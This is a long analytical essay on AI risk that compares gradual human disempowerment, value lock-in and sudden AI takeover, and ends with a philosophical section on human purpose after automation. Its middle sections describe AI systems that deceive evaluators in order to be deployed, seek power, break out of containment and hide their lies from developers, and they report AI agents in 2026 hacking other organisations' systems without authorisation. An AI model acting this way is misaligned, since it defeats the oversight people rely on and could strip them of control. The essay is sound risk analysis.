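The AI systems that did the daily work might still change as they learned. The institution could guard against this by restarting an untouched copy of the original whenever an important question arose. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them debate or vote. If a line of philosophical reasoning kept changing the copies' values, a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid that reasoning.

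The institution would also have to survive opponents and natural disasters. If it had unchallenged military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents' systems, watch anyone who might build a rival, and store what it needed to rebuild. The main remaining threats would be aliens more powerful than the institution and eventually running out of usable resources.

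In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds other ways that values could persist. A leader who could live indefinitely, or copy his own mind, would never need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design new beings, including AI systems and perhaps their own descendants, to approve of the regime. Rulers would then need little surveillance, since nobody would want to rebel. MacAskill also answers the objection that history has never stayed the same for long. He replies that past change doesn't rule out a lasting end state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot.

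This is the only proposed mechanism that could plausibly push the yearly chance of recovery below one in a million. But *AGI and Lock-in* mainly claims that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. It assumes that people learn to give AI systems stable goals, and it describes a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution. It also acknowledges that very few people might want to create an institution they couldn't later change. MacAskill isn't confident that the events he describes will happen either. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of that variance unresolved.

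Gradual disempowerment also fits this mechanism awkwardly. In the standard account, people lose control through competition and convenience without anybody planning it, whereas somebody has to write a permanent constitution and have enough power to impose it. If a civilisation kept drifting, people might at some point regain control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, anyone could easily give AI systems any lasting goal, and no set of values had a competitive advantage over the others. Each condition seems possible, but the argument requires all four.

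Lock-in, on their definition, happens when a feature of the long-term future changes from uncertain to largely settled. World C could therefore be locked in even if its fashions, laws and governments changed every decade, as long as human control remained out of reach.

An AI system that could enforce a dictator's wishes for a million years could instead protect people's ability to recover, by enforcing regular elections and a right to amend the constitution.

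### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, where each loss of influence leads to the next and nothing counteracts the trend. He thinks this leaves out much of how societies change.

People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, because frightened customers withdraw their money. A prediction of disempowerment could instead prevent the outcome it describes, if it alarmed enough people into acting. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI, and it could come before the technology does.

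People also organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, and activists have held hunger strikes outside AI companies. Jedlička expects further conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and those who have lost their jobs or independence to it. The second group would include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop differently, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

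Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to notice the loss happening or to coordinate to stop it. Citizens might face lobbying by companies that profit from automation, and might find it harder to organise if governments used AI to influence their beliefs. Limits on AI would also reduce its benefits, and the greater the reduction, the more companies and countries would gain by evading the limits.

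The best reply to Jedlička is that nearly all his examples come from periods when people were still needed. Screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios had no adequate replacement for them. His evidence is a good reason to expect resistance while people are losing their influence, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed once they have lost it. Even the machine-breakers, who lived in an economy full of human workers, had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. He also concedes that a government might suppress an upheaval and emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or set a society's path permanently.

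His criticism is therefore a reason to think a worldwide slide into World C is less likely, but it doesn't show that people could get out of World C once there. It also undermines predictions of the slide that extrapolate from present trends. If resistance works mainly in the early stages, the chance of recovery starts fairly high and falls as automation proceeds, so whether the loss is permanent could depend on politics over a few decades.

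### Signs that recovery is becoming harder

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. These figures would measure how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back, since a country might delegate nearly everything and still be able to undo the delegation within a year.

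Trying to reverse the loss would be more informative. Hospitals could measure how well doctors work without AI, as the Polish study did, and then how long they take to regain their old standard. Power companies and tax offices could run without their AI systems for a week each year. If they needed more preparation every time, or gave up the exercise because it had become too dangerous, recovery would be getting harder.

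Past attempts at reversal are also evidence of whether the loss could be reversed. A government may vote to withdraw an AI system from the courts and find five years later that judges still use it. Official complaints procedures can hide this kind of failure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution listens to objections and uses the appearance of consent to delegate more. The number of decisions an institution reverses is therefore a better measure of public control than the number of complaints it receives.

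One could estimate how many people in the security forces would have to cooperate for a government to cancel an election and stay in power. A fall from several hundred thousand to a few dozen would be a grave sign, even if the government was popular and nobody was protesting. A lack of protest would not be reassuring in itself, since revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them. It would also be a bad sign if countries came to depend on the same few AI systems, or if someone gave these systems rules that no later government could amend. But if even one heavily automated country restored human control over its economy and army, and remained prosperous and independent for a generation, that would be strong evidence that others could too.

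## How this differs from extinction and sudden takeover

Extinction is an outcome, whereas takeover and gradual disempowerment are processes, either of which could in principle end in World C, D or E. The two processes differ in how people lose control, which affects what evidence bears on each and what might prevent it.

### The takeover argument

The classic argument rests on two ideas that Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014) and that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, if an AI system is programmed to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it try to win. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched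 on and acquiring resources. In a thought experiment attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, someone asks an advanced system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Even without any malice in the system, people are obstacles to it because they use resources it needs and might turn it off.

These ideas describe what could happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned them into an argument about what will happen by 2070. It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

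1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
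4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together they will do serious damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower almost all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Deception connects the third premise to the fourth. A system with long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well in tests, because passing them leads to deployment, where it can do more. Good test results may therefore reveal little about its goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as a longer list of claims, adds that this requires some systems to be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

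The fifth premise doesn't automatically hold. Carlsmith points out that a system better than any human at some tasks can't do everything, and might still need money, computing power, human helpers or control of factories. It would also face people and other AI systems trying to stop it. But he thinks losing control of such a system would differ in kind from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or hide from the people cleaning it up.

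Carlsmith does not assume a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a single dominant system. Many misaligned systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no say, much as chimpanzees have no say in a world that no single human rules. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, defend a more extreme version. They expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, and according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, they apply this to any group that builds it with anything like current techniques. They expect the machines to win the resulting conflict as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. Everyone dies in this version, whereas Carlsmith's argument would hold even if everyone survived.

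### Which premises gradual disempowerment needs

Gradual disempowerment shares the first two premises, or something like them, but it replaces the next two.

| Premise | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI systems | needed | needed, for nearly all useful work |
| Strong incentives to use them | needed | needed |
| AI systems with misaligned goals | needed | not needed |
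| AI systems that seek power | needed | not needed |
| Deception by AI systems | makes it easier | not needed |
| One system far ahead of all rivals | needed only in some versions | not needed |
| Competition that replaces people | makes it easier | needed |
| Institutions that stop serving people they don't need | not needed | needed |

Gradual disempowerment requires fewer assumptions about AI systems than sudden takeover, but it is not necessarily more likely. It also depends on assumptions about institutions, and the evidence for those is mixed, particularly in established democracies. In addition, it requires AI to be useful across more of the economy. A system that excelled at hacking and biology might take over while most people still had jobs, whereas people become economically unnecessary only once machines can also cook, build, nurse and manage.

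Gradual disempowerment fits Carlsmith's sixth premise less well. He limits the premise to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and allows that sharing power with AI might be right if people chose it deliberately and with full knowledge. In the gradual case, people agree to each step but not to the result. By his standard they haven't chosen the result, because they didn't know where the steps led, but no AI system has forced it on them either. Someone who accepts the sixth premise because a hostile seizure of power seems plainly bad would need a further reason to accept it in the gradual case.

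### Christiano's two failures

Christiano's online essay *What failure looks like* (2019) falls between these extremes. It describes a slow failure and a fast one. Both scenarios assume that AI developers fail at what the essay calls intent alignment, which roughly means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

The slow failure begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A police force wants to prevent crimes, but it can measure how many crimes people report. An AI system that learns by trial and error to lower the number of reports may suppress complaints and give people a false sense of security. Companies would similarly pursue profit by manipulating customers, and investors who wanted to change the world might get advisers who only convinced them that they had. People would correct such problems for a while, but eventually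 the corrections would become too complicated for them, and they would leave the work to more AI systems with measurable targets.

Christiano expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This resembles gradual disempowerment, but the cause is different. The police chief in Christiano's example doesn't get what she wants. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the public might lose influence even if she got exactly the force she wanted, one that prevented crime at half the cost, because it would no longer need human officers.

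In Christiano's fast failure, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake or to serve some other goal. Training could favour them unintentionally, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. While they are weak, they make themselves useful. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts so many automated systems at once that people could not recover if the rest failed too. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now gain more by securing influence after the disaster, and the failures spread.

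Humans could also lose control without a disaster. Once armies and bureaucracies run mostly on AI, a general might give an order and find that nothing happens. He could order an investigation, but the investigators would depend on the same systems.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objects that its wording encourages readers to imagine a loss of control without force. He argues that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems with bad goals would either control such an army or be able to build one, and could take what people owned. His argument seems right about Christiano's scenarios, but it applies to gradual disempowerment only if AI systems or their owners eventually want something that people refuse to give up.

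### Accumulating damage

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risks to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually may not be minor in total.

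Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. Fake images and recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who distrust all official information will struggle to agree on how to respond to an attack on their power supply. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to argue that a fairly small shock could then make the whole system collapse.

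*Why do we need social singularity?* groups Kasirzadeh's account with that of Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe gradual processes, but in Kasirzadeh's, the economy and the state become so fragile that they fail. In gradual disempowerment, they may work better than ever, and the problem is that they work without people. A society could avoid the collapse Kasirzadeh describes by automating its power grid so well that no attack succeeded, but this would not help it avoid World C.

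Her account also needs an explanation of why the collapse would be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't support the whole chain, and it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that survivors could never rebuild.

### Kinds and degrees of lost control

Policymakers mostly discuss these scenarios as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control, either because someone designed or instructed them to or because they have goals nobody intended. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, or that give people little incentive to try. Researchers have focused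 most on active loss that nobody intended.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that cases where control can't be regained could leave humanity completely marginalised rather than extinct.

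This definition still covers gradual disempowerment only partly. Suppose every AI system in the world has an owner who can switch it off, so every system is under someone's control. Any firm or country that switched its systems off alone would still lose ground to its competitors. Nobody would control how the systems together change the world, even though each owner could switch off their own.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits the gradual case even less well. It concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's list of possible sources of this risk. The listed sources, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all concern what a model does, and voluntary delegation isn't among them.

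In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead grade loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be stopped only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to place on this scale, and four of those end in extinction.

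They use economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, with about $1.4 billion as the line between a deviation and something worse. They explicitly exclude human disempowerment because it is uncertain. If output in World C grew a hundredfold while people lost all influence over it, their measure would count this as an enormous gain. The scale suits blackouts, pandemics and wars, but a government that relied on it alone would not notice people losing control while the economy grew.

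### The scenarios compared

| | Takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | AI systems that seek power against human wishes | Many people and AI systems, none of which need intend the collapse | Companies, governments and individuals who delegate to AI |
| Speed | Days in some versions, years in others | Years of damage, then a rapid collapse | Probably decades |
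| Deaths | Anywhere from few to everyone | Probably very many | Possibly none, but everyone in the worst case |
| Warning signs | AI systems lie, evade controls or acquire resources without permission | Failures grow more frequent and spread further | Institutions depend less on people and ignore them more often |
| Point of no return | AI systems can defeat any attempt to stop them | Society is too fragile to survive the next large shock | Unclear; people can no longer make institutions change course |
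| Chance of recovery | Very low, because the AI systems would resist | Depends on what the survivors still have and know | Fairly high at first, then falling |
| Kind of evidence | Tests of AI systems, incidents, arguments about goals | Past failures of connected systems | Economics and political history |
| Main remedy | Align, test and restrict AI systems, or don't build them | Make infrastructure and institutions more resilient | Keep or create ways for people to control institutions |

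The labels "sudden" and "gradual" describe only the second row. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes sudden loss of control as caused by a single competent AI agent following a fairly direct path to disaster. Gradual loss involves many agents, nobody intends it, and its causes interact in complicated ways. These features often occur together, but they don't have to. In Carlsmith's argument, a takeover could involve many AI systems and last several years. Gradual disempowerment might take only a decade if governments automated their armies and tax offices very quickly.

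Chin compares sudden loss to the Chilean coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule in a day and led to 17 years of dictatorship. Chin's analogy for gradual loss is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms that firms had adopted over many years reacted to one another and briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. The coup shows how fast an organised group can overthrow an established system, but not that the result is permanent. The flash crash fits Kasirzadeh's account of a slow build-up followed by sudden failure, but it is a poor model of gradual disempowerment, because prices rebounded within half an hour and everybody could see that something had gone wrong.

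His point about remedies is more useful. Someone worried about a sudden takeover can act early, for example by halting development before AI systems become dangerously good at AI research. Early action is much harder with gradual loss, because it starts with AI systems that are good at many kinds of work, which is what people want from them. Most prevention therefore has to happen later, when societies decide how to use the systems and how to provide for the people they replace.

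### Why aligning every AI system might not be enough

If every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, the third premise of Carlsmith's argument would be false and takeover by misaligned systems would not happen. Gradual disempowerment could still continue, because what the owners want is one of its causes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers systemic and note that no single AI system has to behave badly for them to arise.

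Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose there are *n* companies, each owned by an equal share of the population. A company gains *g* if it replaces its staff with AI. Each replacement also slightly weakens everyone's influence over society, a harm worth *h* in total that falls equally on all the owners. A company's owners bear only *h*/*n* of the harm that their own decision causes, so they profit from replacing people, even though everyone loses if all companies do it, whenever

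$$\frac{h}{n} < g < h$$

Suppose replacement gains a company's owners $1 million and does $3 million of harm, shared equally among the owners of 1,000 companies. Each company's owners then bear only $3,000 of the harm from their own decision. But if all 1,000 companies choose replacement, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $3 million. An AI adviser that served its client perfectly would have recommended replacement every time, and each client would have been right to accept.

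The model treats lost influence as if it had a price, and it assumes that the harm exceeds the gain, which a critic would dispute. It still shows that obedience is the wrong remedy for a problem of this form. An AI system that cared about humanity as a whole might refuse to help, but a company with a choice would have an obvious reason to buy an obedient system instead.

Aligned AI could still make the problem easier to solve. Christiano, replying to comments on his essay, suggests that systems with the right intentions may help people deal with other dangers. In the example, every group of owners would be $2 million better off if all the companies agreed to keep their staff. AI systems could draft such an agreement, check that companies complied and point out loopholes. They would do so only if enough owners, voters or governments asked them to, and the companies would have to agree while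 those people could still enforce the agreement.

Alignment also does not rule out every sudden loss of control. An obedient AI army would follow a general who was staging a coup. Stix and colleagues add that even perfectly aligned systems could malfunction, which might cause such a loss of control if they already had access to critical infrastructure.

### Where the scenarios meet

Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but the hunger in World D falls far short of that. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live in many places, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and might adapt. A remote farming community that buys and sells very little could survive food and energy prices that ruined a city. For extinction to follow, the automated economy would have to reach that community too, perhaps by taking its land or by changing the air, water or climate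 on which all human life depends. This could happen without any intent to kill, because those with power might have no wish to keep people alive.

Dependence on AI also makes takeover easier. Carlsmith expects that a power-seeking system could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. Today it would have to persuade, pay or threaten thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or call the police. If machines already did that work, most of these obstacles would be gone.

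Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to give AI systems more important work. A country might enter it without any dramatic event and remain in it for years.

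Christiano describes a related point of no return in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety. He argues that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. At that stage, it would matter less whether the AI systems had planned a takeover all along, because the delegation alone would have given them the ability to take over.

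A catastrophe or failed takeover could also speed up or slow gradual disempowerment. After a catastrophe, a damaged government might hand emergency powers to AI systems because nobody else could organise food and medicine quickly enough, and might never take those powers back. A failed takeover, however, could frighten people into slowing disempowerment. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents made some countries build far fewer nuclear power stations. If an AI system tried to seize a port, voters might demand human managers in every port, and governments would then find those managers harder to ignore.

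### The unauthorised actions of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents acted without authorisation, including by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Such cases can count as loss of control under the European code's definition, because people failed to direct the systems reliably. Stix and colleagues argue that even an AI system that cheats on a test might qualify under this definition. The International AI Safety Report's much narrower definition excludes incidents after which people regained control without extreme difficulty.

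Carlsmith had described in advance what such events would be evidence for. He calls them "warning shots", cases in which fairly weak systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or obtain resources without permission. They show that developers' methods don't reliably keep AI systems within the limits set for them, which supports his third premise and a mild form of the fourth. They are weaker evidence for the fifth, because a system can break rules to finish a task without having any lasting interest in power, and getting into one company's computers is far from disempowering humanity.

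A year without known incidents afterwards would not necessarily be reassuring, because the systems might have become better at avoiding detection rather than safer. Carlsmith warns that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging which violations people would notice.

Gradual disempowerment predicts no such incidents. In a typical case, an AI system does exactly what its employer asked, slightly more cheaply than the person who used to do it. Rapid progress towards World C is possible in a year without any break-ins, and even a hundred break-ins would bring it closer only if people responded by giving up more control. How people respond is therefore more relevant evidence than the number of incidents. If companies and governments restricted AI agents after an incident and accepted the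 disadvantage, that would suggest people can sometimes resist competitive pressure. If they all agreed that the agents were unsafe but kept using them because their rivals did, that would support the claim that people can't stop delegating even when they want to.

### Probabilities

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5 per cent that the scenario described by his six premises would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2022, he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls it highly unstable. The estimate is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, so small changes to each one compound. Six premises at 61 per cent each would give about 5 per cent, and six at 68 per cent would give about 10 per cent.

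This figure covers only misaligned systems that seek power. There seems to be no comparable estimate for gradual disempowerment. Chin and Stix et al. deliberately give no probabilities for the scenarios they classify. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

Sienicki and Sienicki show why a figure for catastrophes can't simply stand in for the missing one. Let *C* be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome even though *C* happens. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

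$$P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(\text{existential outcome without } C)$$

If *C* has a probability of 10 per cent and *Q* is 80 per cent, the first part is 2 per cent. The second part includes bloodless takeovers and permanent losses of agency that nobody experienced as a disaster. Reporting only the 2 per cent means assuming that the second part is zero.

Only some reasons for doubting an AI takeover also apply to gradual disempowerment. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be capable enough has reason to think both unlikely. But expecting engineers to solve alignment is a reason to dismiss only takeover. It may even be a reason to worry more about gradual disempowerment, since people will hand over more of their work to machines they can trust.

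## Whether people need to be needed

Suppose engineers align every AI system, the state pays everyone a generous income, and elections still decide what governments do. People might still have nothing to do that anybody needs. Keynes dreaded that prospect, and World B is the case in which his fear comes true. The argument that people would lose their purpose along with their usefulness has three premises:

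1. People have purpose only if their efforts matter.
2. Efforts matter only if they are needed.
3. Once machines do everything better and more cheaply, nobody's efforts are needed.

If all three are true, World A is impossible, because its people have purpose although nobody needs their work.

Having a purpose means having worthwhile aims that one's own effort helps to achieve, so it is hard to deny that purpose requires efforts that matter. The word "needed", however, is ambiguous. A man who practises a Chopin nocturne every evening needs to practise, because he will never play it well otherwise, but nobody else needs him to. The argument fails for him on either meaning of the word. If "needed" means needed for his own aim, his practice is still needed, however well machines play. If it means needed by other people, his practice was never needed, and it seems to matter anyway.

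### Aims that machines could take over

The argument works better for a surgeon who wants her patients to recover. If she fell ill today, a colleague would take over her operations, so she is already replaceable. But the colleague would be no better at them, and some of his own patients would have to wait. Once a machine operates better than any human, she would only make her patients worse off by operating on them herself.

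Philosophers call this loss of the chance to bring about valuable results an "achievement gap". Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, notes that Knell and Rüther (2023) add a "striving gap". They argue that nobody can rationally aim at something they know they can't do, so the surgeon couldn't keep her purpose by trying to help once she knew she couldn't. Sisyphus, condemned by the gods to roll a boulder uphill for ever, might have hoped on his first day to leave it at the top, but not after watching it roll down a thousand times.

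This seems right, and the loss would be serious, because many of the aims people most admire, such as curing a disease, are of this kind. But automation can't remove every result that depends on people. The inhabitants of Worlds A and B govern themselves. Machines could design a town's new hospital, but if they also decided whether to build a hospital or a park, the town would not be governing itself. Anyone who cares about politics would still have something to do, though few people want to spend their lives on it.

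Mishra (2026, *Obsolescence without hostility*) thinks private aims can't make up for no longer being needed. On his account, scarcity forced people to take part in society, taking part gave them roles, and those roles brought recognition and purpose. If AI systems run production, government and creative work without human help, human action stops being "causally load-bearing", a result he calls "extinction by success".

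The history is plausible, but it doesn't prove that purpose depends on necessity, since nobody has lived without scarcity long enough to find out. Very few people affect collective outcomes even now. A postman could have chosen another career without changing the course of history, and a single vote almost never decides a national election. Mishra could reply that postmen together keep a country running and that each has a share in this. That shared contribution would disappear, but it is only one source of people's sense of purpose.

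### From agents to recipients

Danaher (2019), in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, worries that people would also do less with the freedom they had left. In his terms, a moral agent forms goals, acts on them and takes responsibility for the results. A moral patient can benefit or suffer from what others do but doesn't pursue moral goals of its own. Healthy adults are both. Danaher doesn't think robots could take away anyone's status as an agent, but he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise.

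He expects people to exercise it less in three areas. At work, machines replace them, and a basic income would be an "agency-denying" solution because people would receive a benefit instead of producing something of value. In government, officials approve recommendations they can't understand. If an algorithm recommends that an official stop someone's welfare payments on suspicion of fraud, and she neither understands the reason nor feels inclined to question it, she contributes little to the decision beyond her approval. In private life, people let software choose whom they date and push them to work out, so they get less practice at persevering and at thinking hard about their own choices.

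Danaher concedes that losing agency in one area may increase it in another. He also accepts that many people find work miserable and that having to earn a living limits their agency. His argument therefore depends on people losing agency in all three areas at roughly the same time, and he has the least evidence for this in private life. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan objects that Danaher has to show that most people would give in to the temptation to over-rely on AI in their personal decisions.

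The charge against basic income also seems too strong. The retired bus driver's pension frees her for her choir and her council meetings. A person who receives an income becomes passive only if she does nothing with it. Some people would do nothing, and machines that could run their lives for them would make this easier.

### A life without ikigai

Ziesche and Yampolskiy use "i-risk" to mean the loss of people's *ikigai*, or reason to live. They distinguish *ikigai kan*, the feeling that life is worth living, from *ikigai taishō*, the activities and experiences that produce the feeling. AI threatens the activities, including creative ones. A composer can still compose for pleasure, but they think he will be frustrated if a machine writes much better music in seconds. They suggest tracking suicide, drug addiction and *hikikomori*, a form of extreme social withdrawal, as rough indicators of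 whether i-risk is increasing.

Being useful is only one part of ikigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy describe ikigai-9, a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with nine statements. Three are about mattering to others: having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed by something or someone. The rest are about things like happiness, curiosity and wanting to develop oneself. A grandmother who has never had a paid job could agree with all nine.

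As a remedy, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that AI systems create virtual activities tailored to each person. Doctors could treat simulated patients, teachers could teach simulated pupils, and scientists could study the physics of invented worlds. The invented worlds are promising, since a physicist can be curious about a problem whether or not anyone needs the answer, but the simulated patients are not. If the patients feel nothing, they don't need a doctor, and the doctor knows it. If they can suffer, somebody has made them ill to give her something to do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge that nobody would be allowed to harm sentient characters, which seems to rule out the version in which the doctor is really useful.

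### Shallow and deep redundancy

Automation might also undermine the efforts people make for themselves. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book explains that Bostrom separates two stages of this: shallow redundancy, the end of nearly all paid work, and deep redundancy, the end of any practical reason to do almost anything oneself. In the second stage, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and AI systems could edit new skills directly into their brains. The pianist who survived the first stage would no longer need to practise, because he could go to bed unable to play the nocturne and wake up able to play it.

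Bostrom's answer to the shallow problem is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy things like conversation, nature, sport and the arts, and he gives historical precedents for it. For the deep problem, The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence". One is "artificial purpose", which means taking on goals that meet no practical need, as climbers of Mount Everest do. Another is "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone you love or making them a gift by hand. Cognitive enhancement could also let people appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics in ways they can't now.

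Bostrom also argues that a life can have meaning without producing anything of value. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that brings good about. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, which people in a utopia would have more opportunity to do. Even if their lives lacked meaning, he thinks intense pleasure and beauty might compensate. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against meaning, and that without this we can't tell whether they would make up for its loss.

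Pleasure and appreciation may make World B a better place to live than it sounds, but they don't give people purpose. Artificial purpose and relationships are more relevant to the argument because they are supposed to do that. Deep redundancy also requires technology far beyond what would be needed to replace every worker. Someone who predicts that people will lose their purpose when their jobs disappear is describing shallow redundancy, where learning the piano still takes practice.

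### Games and chosen difficulty

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the classic account of artificial purpose in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. Machines can't take over an aim that includes following such rules oneself, just as a runner hasn't run a marathon if a robot carries her across the finishing line.

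Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and people have only games left. These games would include much of what we now call work. A scientist, for example, could decline to look up an answer the computers already had, because he wanted to discover it himself.

Knell and Rüther doubt that games can provide meaning. They change the story of Sisyphus so that the boulder rolls down a million times and then stays at the top. Like a golfer, he now has an attainable goal and an unnecessary obstacle, but his task hardly seems more meaningful. The example is unfair to Suits, though, because Sisyphus has not chosen the task, and it takes no skill and offers no company. A mountaineer who spends ten years preparing to climb a difficult route with her friends would be a fairer test, and most people would probably say that she has a purpose.

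Knell and Rüther could reply that climbing is good for her but not meaningful, because a meaningful activity has to aim at something of objective value, such as knowledge, beauty or helping others. If so, games can't provide meaning, but they can still give people purpose in the weaker sense of having aims that seem worth pursuing.

At the end of his book, Suits also raises the possibility that people who discovered they were only playing games would conclude that their lives were not worth living. This is a prediction about psychology, and present-day players give some evidence against it. Mountaineers climb knowing that nobody needs them at the top. But most of them also have jobs or families, so they have not tested what life is like with only games.

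Knell and Rüther's own proposal relies less on games. They would give everyone the chance of a small part-time job in care or teaching, which they think will need people because machines lack real empathy. They would also count the effort of understanding a theory or a symphony as meaningful, even for people who never produce one. They admit that people with little talent for caring and little interest in art or science would have less meaningful lives than everyone else. The part about jobs also depends on a contestable prediction about machines. The part about understanding does not, because someone who wants to understand relativity has to do the understanding herself, at least until technology can put it directly into her brain.

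### People nobody could replace

Relationships are the clearest case of being needed without being economically useful. A man in a nursing home looks forward to his daughter's visit every Sunday. A robot might be more patient with him and tell better stories, but it couldn't replace her, because he wants to see her in particular rather than just anyone who is good company.

Most people have someone of this kind, and they would have more time for them if they didn't have to work. Such relationships could still weaken if people came to prefer machines. Danaher opens his paper with an episode of the cartoon *Futurama* in which a teenager gets a robot girlfriend and loses interest in everyone else. He calls the argument hyperbolic, but a milder version seems possible. If the father came to prefer an AI companion that never contradicted him, his daughter might notice that he no longer minded when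 she missed a Sunday. She would have lost something that no income could replace. But this loss would not result from the end of paid work, since it could happen while everyone still had a job.

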